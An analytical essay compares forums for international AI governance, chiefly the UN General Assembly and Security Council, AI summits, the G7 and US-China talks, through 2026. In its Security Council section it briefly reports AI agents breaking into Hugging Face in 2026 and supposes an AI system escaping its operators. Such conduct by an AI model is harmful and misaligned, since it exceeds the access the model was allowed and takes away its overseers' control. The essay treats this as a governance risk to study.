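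Drafters therefore prefer proposals that require nobody to give anything up. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution from Tajikistan that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence from 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). The day may give campaigners an occasion to hold events.

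Voting is the alternative, but many delegates regard it as a failure. Uruguay and Mexico expressed regret that anyone had asked for a vote on the Scientific Panel, even though the result was 117 to 2 in its favor. Votes also take time. In December 2025, procedural objections to one amendment delayed the Assembly so much that it had to postpone the rest of its Third Committee's drafts (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*).

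**Turnover** means campaigners keep having to start again. The people asking for a special session on AGI wrote to Philémon Yang in 2024 and had dinner with Annalena Baerbock in 2025. Rahman now holds the Assembly presidency and will leave in September 2027. Guterres goes at the end of December, and the top of the UN will lose much of its institutional memory of the subject. Continuity is greater lower down, where the members of the Scientific Panel serve until February 2029. A new Secretary-General could also help. Kingdon counted a change of office-holder among the things that open policy windows, and someone starting a five-year term has longer to see a proposal through than Guterres had in September.

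### What better information could not change

A simple calculation helps distinguish governments that do not understand the danger from those that understand it but have other interests. Suppose a government supports an international agreement on AI if *p* × *L* × *r* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *L* is the country's loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the risk that the agreement would remove, and *C* is the growth, profit or power the country would lose under the agreement.

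Two governments could agree about the danger and still disagree about signing an agreement. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe (*p*) at 2 percent and the loss it would cause (*L*) at 100 units, and both expect the agreement to halve the risk. Each would then gain 1 unit (0.02 × 100 × 0.5). The first government has no AI industry and would lose 0.2 units by signing, so it signs. The second is home to the leading companies and would lose 3, so it refuses. Campaigners could win over the second government by convincing it that the chance of catastrophe is above 6 percent. But if it expects its main rival to cheat, so that the agreement would remove only a tenth of the risk, they would have to convince it that the chance is above 30 percent.

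Briefings, demonstrations and scientific reports mainly affect *p* and *L*. They can help the minister who thinks AI means chatbots, the ambassador who has no technical adviser and the official who believes the warnings are only advertising. They may also help counter Kratsios's claim that existential risk is an ideological fixation. They affect *C* much less, and *r* depends mostly on whether governments can check on one another. A reliable way for the United States and China to verify what AI systems each is training might therefore do more than another briefing.

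Developing countries would give up little by accepting limits on frontier AI, unless the limits also kept the technology from them. Their conflict with richer states is mostly over access, and money and computing power could ease it. Evidence about loss of control, however strong, would not persuade them to give up their own development.

The calculation leaves out that governments also form their beliefs to suit their interests. An administration that wants its companies to win a race has a motive to find the evidence of danger weak, while a state that wants to restrain a rival has a motive to find it strong. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis from Chatham House, a London think tank, concluding that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. A crisis would be harder to explain away than a report, but even a serious accident might leave Washington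 and Beijing unwilling to accept the same inspectors, because it could make governments value an agreement more without reducing what they would have to give up for it.

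## Is the General Assembly the right place to do this?

The General Assembly is the best place to reach many leaders at once, but a poor place to get commitments from the governments that host frontier AI developers. Those governments have mostly dealt with AI in smaller groups or on their own. Campaigners can also approach leaders through the Security Council, the international AI summits, the G7 and G20, US-China talks, or national capitals.

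| Forum | Who is present | United States and China | Room for technical detail | What it can decide | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states; 113 heads of state and government in 2026 | Both, but the US opposes UN governance of AI | Little in speeches, more in briefings | Recommendations and new UN bodies | Months to years |
| Security Council | 15 members and invited speakers | Both, with vetoes | Some, from expert briefers | Binding decisions, but none on AI so far | Days, if the permanent members agree |
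| AI summits | Countries and companies the host invites | US usually; China varies | Most at Bletchley | Voluntary pledges | About one summit a year |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | US only | Some, in closed sessions with company chiefs | Voluntary pledges | Weeks to months |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Little among leaders | Voluntary pledges | One summit a year |
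| US-China talks | Two governments | Both | A lot, if both send experts | Whatever the two accept | Months |
| National capitals | One government | Each at home | The most | Laws and orders | Days for an order, years for a law |

### The Security Council before 2026

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, António Guterres backed calls for a new UN body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the climate panel (IPCC). The atomic agency sends inspectors, the aviation organization sets standards and the climate panel assesses science. The Assembly later created only the last kind, a scientific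 panel.

The United States held the second meeting on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. One of the briefers was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Guterres urged the Council to lead by example in preventing destabilizing military uses of AI (Global Issues, *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). Most speakers agreed that AI had great potential and that countries should cooperate on its risks, which was easy to agree on because it didn't commit any country to act (Digital Watch Observatory, *9821st meeting*).

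South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. The transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), shows how much an expert can convey in such a setting. Yoshua Bengio covered the pace of progress, concentrated power, misuse, misalignment, verification and red lines in roughly 1,300 words. He told the Council that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He also said that scientists do not know how to make AI reliably follow instructions, but did not explain why training goes wrong. His examples of current problems were chatbots that had endangered people in a mental health crisis, and deepfakes, which are closer to misuse than to misalignment.

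Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, spoke next and argued for smaller models that more countries could afford to build. She did not mention loss of control. Lee then borrowed the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, which could grow up to devour people or become a companion. A leader who heard all three would have learned that serious people are worried, but probably could not have explained why to a colleague.

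Security Council members disagreed about whether AI belonged on the Council's agenda. *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, reports that some members wanted the Council to anticipate new threats. Others preferred wider discussion in the General Assembly and specialized forums, and Russia worried about prejudging talks already under way elsewhere. As a result, the Council produced little. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed a joint statement on AI that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025, but the statement came from four of the Council's 15 members, all of them in the EU, and was not a Council decision.

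### "Aware but Unwired"

*Aware but Unwired* is the subtitle of the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a New York University study of why the Council has talked about AI so much and done so little. Its researchers found five gaps:

- The Council has no structured access to technical experts on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
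- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It has barely worked out when AI could amount to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter, a finding it needs before it can impose sanctions or authorize force.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and peacekeeping.

The study is about AI in conflict, but the gaps in expertise, responsibility and legal threshold would matter at least as much if an AI system escaped its operators. The Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors, usually states. No government directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so it is hard to see whom the Council would have acted against.

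The first gap is the easiest to close. In October 2024 all 15 members of the Security Council agreed to a Swiss-drafted statement that committed it to consider scientific advances more systematically (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two years later the New York University researchers found that the Council still had no systematic way to use the expertise that other UN bodies were building. The Scientific Panel's co-chairs have a right to brief the General Assembly, but Bengio has spoken to the Council only when the country holding its presidency invited him.

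According to the study, the Council mostly has the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. The permanent members do not have the agreement needed to create a dedicated committee on AI, so the researchers recommend regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups. They expect less resistance to using AI for peacekeeping than to regulating military AI. The Council's informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 did focus on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. Three weeks later France convened its briefing on AI safety, so members can discuss this harder subject when the country holding the presidency insists.

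### AI summits and the G7

Britain gathered a fairly small group, including the United States and China, at Bletchley in 2023 to discuss frontier AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, which is perhaps the most concrete result of the series. The subject had broadened by the Paris summit in February 2025, where the official statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

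The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew hundreds of thousands of people. It was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). The "frontier AI commitments" announced there covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving systems in neglected languages. Sam Altman warned that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but he and the other company chiefs spoke to a hall more than half empty.

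Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and that it contained no concrete commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later put the total at 89 countries and the EU. China had barely taken part in the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and Michael Kratsios had used it to repeat that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Both governments could still sign the declaration because it did not require them to do anything.

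The summits therefore reached more governments over time but dealt less with the danger they were set up to discuss. The longer guest list may not be the cause, since the American government changed in between and each host chose its own theme. Letting the host choose the theme is a weakness of the format, because campaigners cannot count on next year's host to care about the same risks.

The G7 is smaller and can discuss the subject in more depth. When its leaders met at Evian, France, in June 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined President Trump and the other leaders for a working session on AI. John Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, thought the leaders needed the session. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), he wrote that all of them had "minimal knowledge" of recent developments and had been shocked by Mythos,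 an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws. He gave no evidence of what each leader knew, but few heads of government have a technical background.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Kirton calculates that G7 members have complied with 74 percent of their past AI and quantum commitments, and the United States with 76 percent. This is better than one might expect from voluntary promises, although a promise to share information is easier to comply with than a limit on what companies may build.

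China is not in the G7, and Bitter notes that the Evian summit did not settle how rules made without China could be universally legitimate. The G20 includes the United States, China and most large developing countries, and its leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi Jinping plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there.

### Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Direct talks can convey more technical detail than a General Assembly speech, but only if both sides send people who understand it.

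The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. MacCarthy and Schonander date the pressure to restart them to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and withheld it from the public. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two governments agreed to a new dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

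MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay this modest. They want experts from both governments to compare tests and safeguards regularly, without either side asking for a concession, and to postpone discussing red lines until the two trust each other more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about what is achievable now, but exchanging testing methods would not stop either government from allowing a dangerous system it wanted to build.

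Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" involving AI, then any "major military operation", which is much narrower. In Geneva that same week, by Lex International's account, the United States helped block legal rules on autonomous weapons. The United States seems willing to agree to a principle in private with its main rival, but not to accept it as law alongside 127 other states.

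### What one capital can do

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to it and to Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved American users. No international body has ever restricted a frontier model in a comparable way. The Assembly had taken eleven months just to agree on how its scientific panel would work.

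The order shows that a leader whose country has a frontier developer can act within days. But the government was trying to keep a powerful tool from foreigners, so the order is not evidence that such a leader will act against loss of control. The order also frightened America's allies, who gave more attention at Evian to building their own AI.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier systems that most other governments hardly need a say. On that view, campaigners should spend their time in Washington and Beijing. Other governments do have some influence if they control machines or materials that chipmakers need, or access to a large market such as the EU. But briefing a minister from a country with neither is unlikely to affect what a developer does next year.

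### The case for the Assembly

The Assembly's main advantage is its universality. According to the UN advisory body's figures for 2024, 118 countries were in none of the seven main AI initiatives outside the UN, seven were in all of them, and the remaining 68 were in some. UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Lennon that AI's impact is global "but its governance is not".

The number of countries outside these initiatives has fallen since 2024. Only 75 countries belonged to any of them that year, so at least 14 of the 89 that later endorsed the New Delhi declaration must have come from the 118 that belonged to none. The number is probably higher, since some of the 75 may not have endorsed it. But 104 UN members did not endorse the declaration, and it contains little about catastrophic risk. Most of the excluded governments have no meeting other than the General Assembly where they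 would regularly hear about loss of control.

The General Assembly's universal membership also has a practical use, because a company could avoid regulation by training its frontier models in a country that doesn't regulate them. For now, few countries have enough chips and electricity to attract such a company, so an agreement among perhaps a dozen would cover most of the risk. That could change as countries in the Gulf and elsewhere build large data centers, and they would be easier to persuade to regulate before they have investments to protect.

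**Legitimacy** matters because rules need governments to apply them. If the G7 drafted a standard without China, India or any African country, many of the countries left out would see it as a way to protect American companies. Even a weak text is harder to dismiss if every member state had a chance to amend it. The New York University researchers add that a principle can gradually become customary international law when states repeat it in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports. It then binds states without a treaty, provided they follow it consistently and believe they are legally obliged to. Their example is human control over weapons. That process has not begun for loss of control over AI, which the Assembly's main AI resolutions leave out.

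**The yearly presence of leaders** is hard to replace. *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reported at least 20 heads of state and government in New Delhi, and attendees noticed fewer senior policymakers than at earlier summits. More than five times as many leaders came to New York that September for the General Assembly. They come every year regardless of the host's views on AI, so an organizer does not have to persuade them to travel.

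Other forums benefit from this too. Of the Council's three AI meetings before 2026, only the one during high-level week was chaired by a head of state. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials also discussed their incident channel in New York on 20 September 2026, two days before the general debate. But they were preparing for Xi's visit to Washington, so they would probably have met without the Assembly.

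### The case against

The Assembly has no binding power over AI, but that is a reason to go elsewhere only if another forum is more likely to produce a binding rule. Natorski finds that states' international commitments on AI are mostly soft law, meaning promises that no court can enforce. The summits and the G7 have produced nothing firmer, and the Security Council could bind states but has not. Only national governments and the EU have made binding rules for frontier AI.

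**Short speeches** are a more serious problem for anyone who wants leaders to understand the danger. The UN asks speakers in the general debate to keep to 15 minutes, and they must also cover wars, debt and the climate. They speak mostly to diplomats, because leaders rarely stay to hear each other. A leader could question an expert for an hour at home, or press a company chief in a closed session like the one at Evian. The Assembly can hold informal briefings, but ambassadors and their staff are the most likely to attend.

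The strongest reason to look elsewhere is that **the leading powers are absent or hostile**. The United States opposes the UN's new AI bodies, and China has used them mainly to talk about access to AI. Kratsios delivered much the same message in New Delhi, so American hostility is not confined to the Assembly. Yet in 2026 the United States also agreed to shared evaluations with the G7 and an incident channel with China. It evidently objects less to cooperation than to institutions in which 193 governments have a say, and campaigners cannot change that feature of the Assembly.

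### Do the forums work in sequence?

Some supporters of the Assembly accept most of these objections and argue for a division of labor, in which the Assembly spreads attention to a danger and smaller groups then make commitments. If they are right, it would be a mistake to judge the Assembly by what it adopts. The record on AI mostly runs in the other direction:

| Subject | Smaller group | Assembly | What changed on the way |
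|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | First AI resolution, March 2024 | The warning of catastrophe disappeared |
| Military AI | Summits in The Hague, February 2023, and Seoul, September 2024 | Resolution of December 2024 | The call for responsible use survived; American support lasted one year |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Resolution of December 2025 | The United States voted against |
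| Control of frontier AI | Paris declaration, November 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call during high-level week, September 2026 | Firmer commitments from fewer governments |

In the first three cases a smaller group acted before the Assembly did. The link is clearest for military AI, because the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the summit in The Hague and then drafted the Assembly's resolution. The US-China dialogue also began with a company's announcement in April and a summit in May, months before leaders met in New York. In these cases the Assembly at most involved more governments in an idea that a few had already accepted. It also lost the most important content in one case and the most important supporter in the other two.

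The fourth case fits the theory better, although the September call was a statement by individual governments, not an Assembly text. Five of the 20 countries that launched it (25 percent) were among the original signatories in Paris seven weeks later. Of the other 173 UN members, only France was (about 0.6 percent). Most of the countries that launched the September call did not sign in Paris, but they were far more likely to sign than other UN members were.

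That still does not show that high-level week changed anyone's mind. Finland and Norway were already worried enough to write the call, and France may simply have invited the governments that had signed it. The summer's incidents could have prompted both documents. The Assembly's most plausible contribution was to give Finland and Norway a deadline for collecting signatures and a chance to ask many ministers in one city. The G7 could not have done this because neither country is a member.
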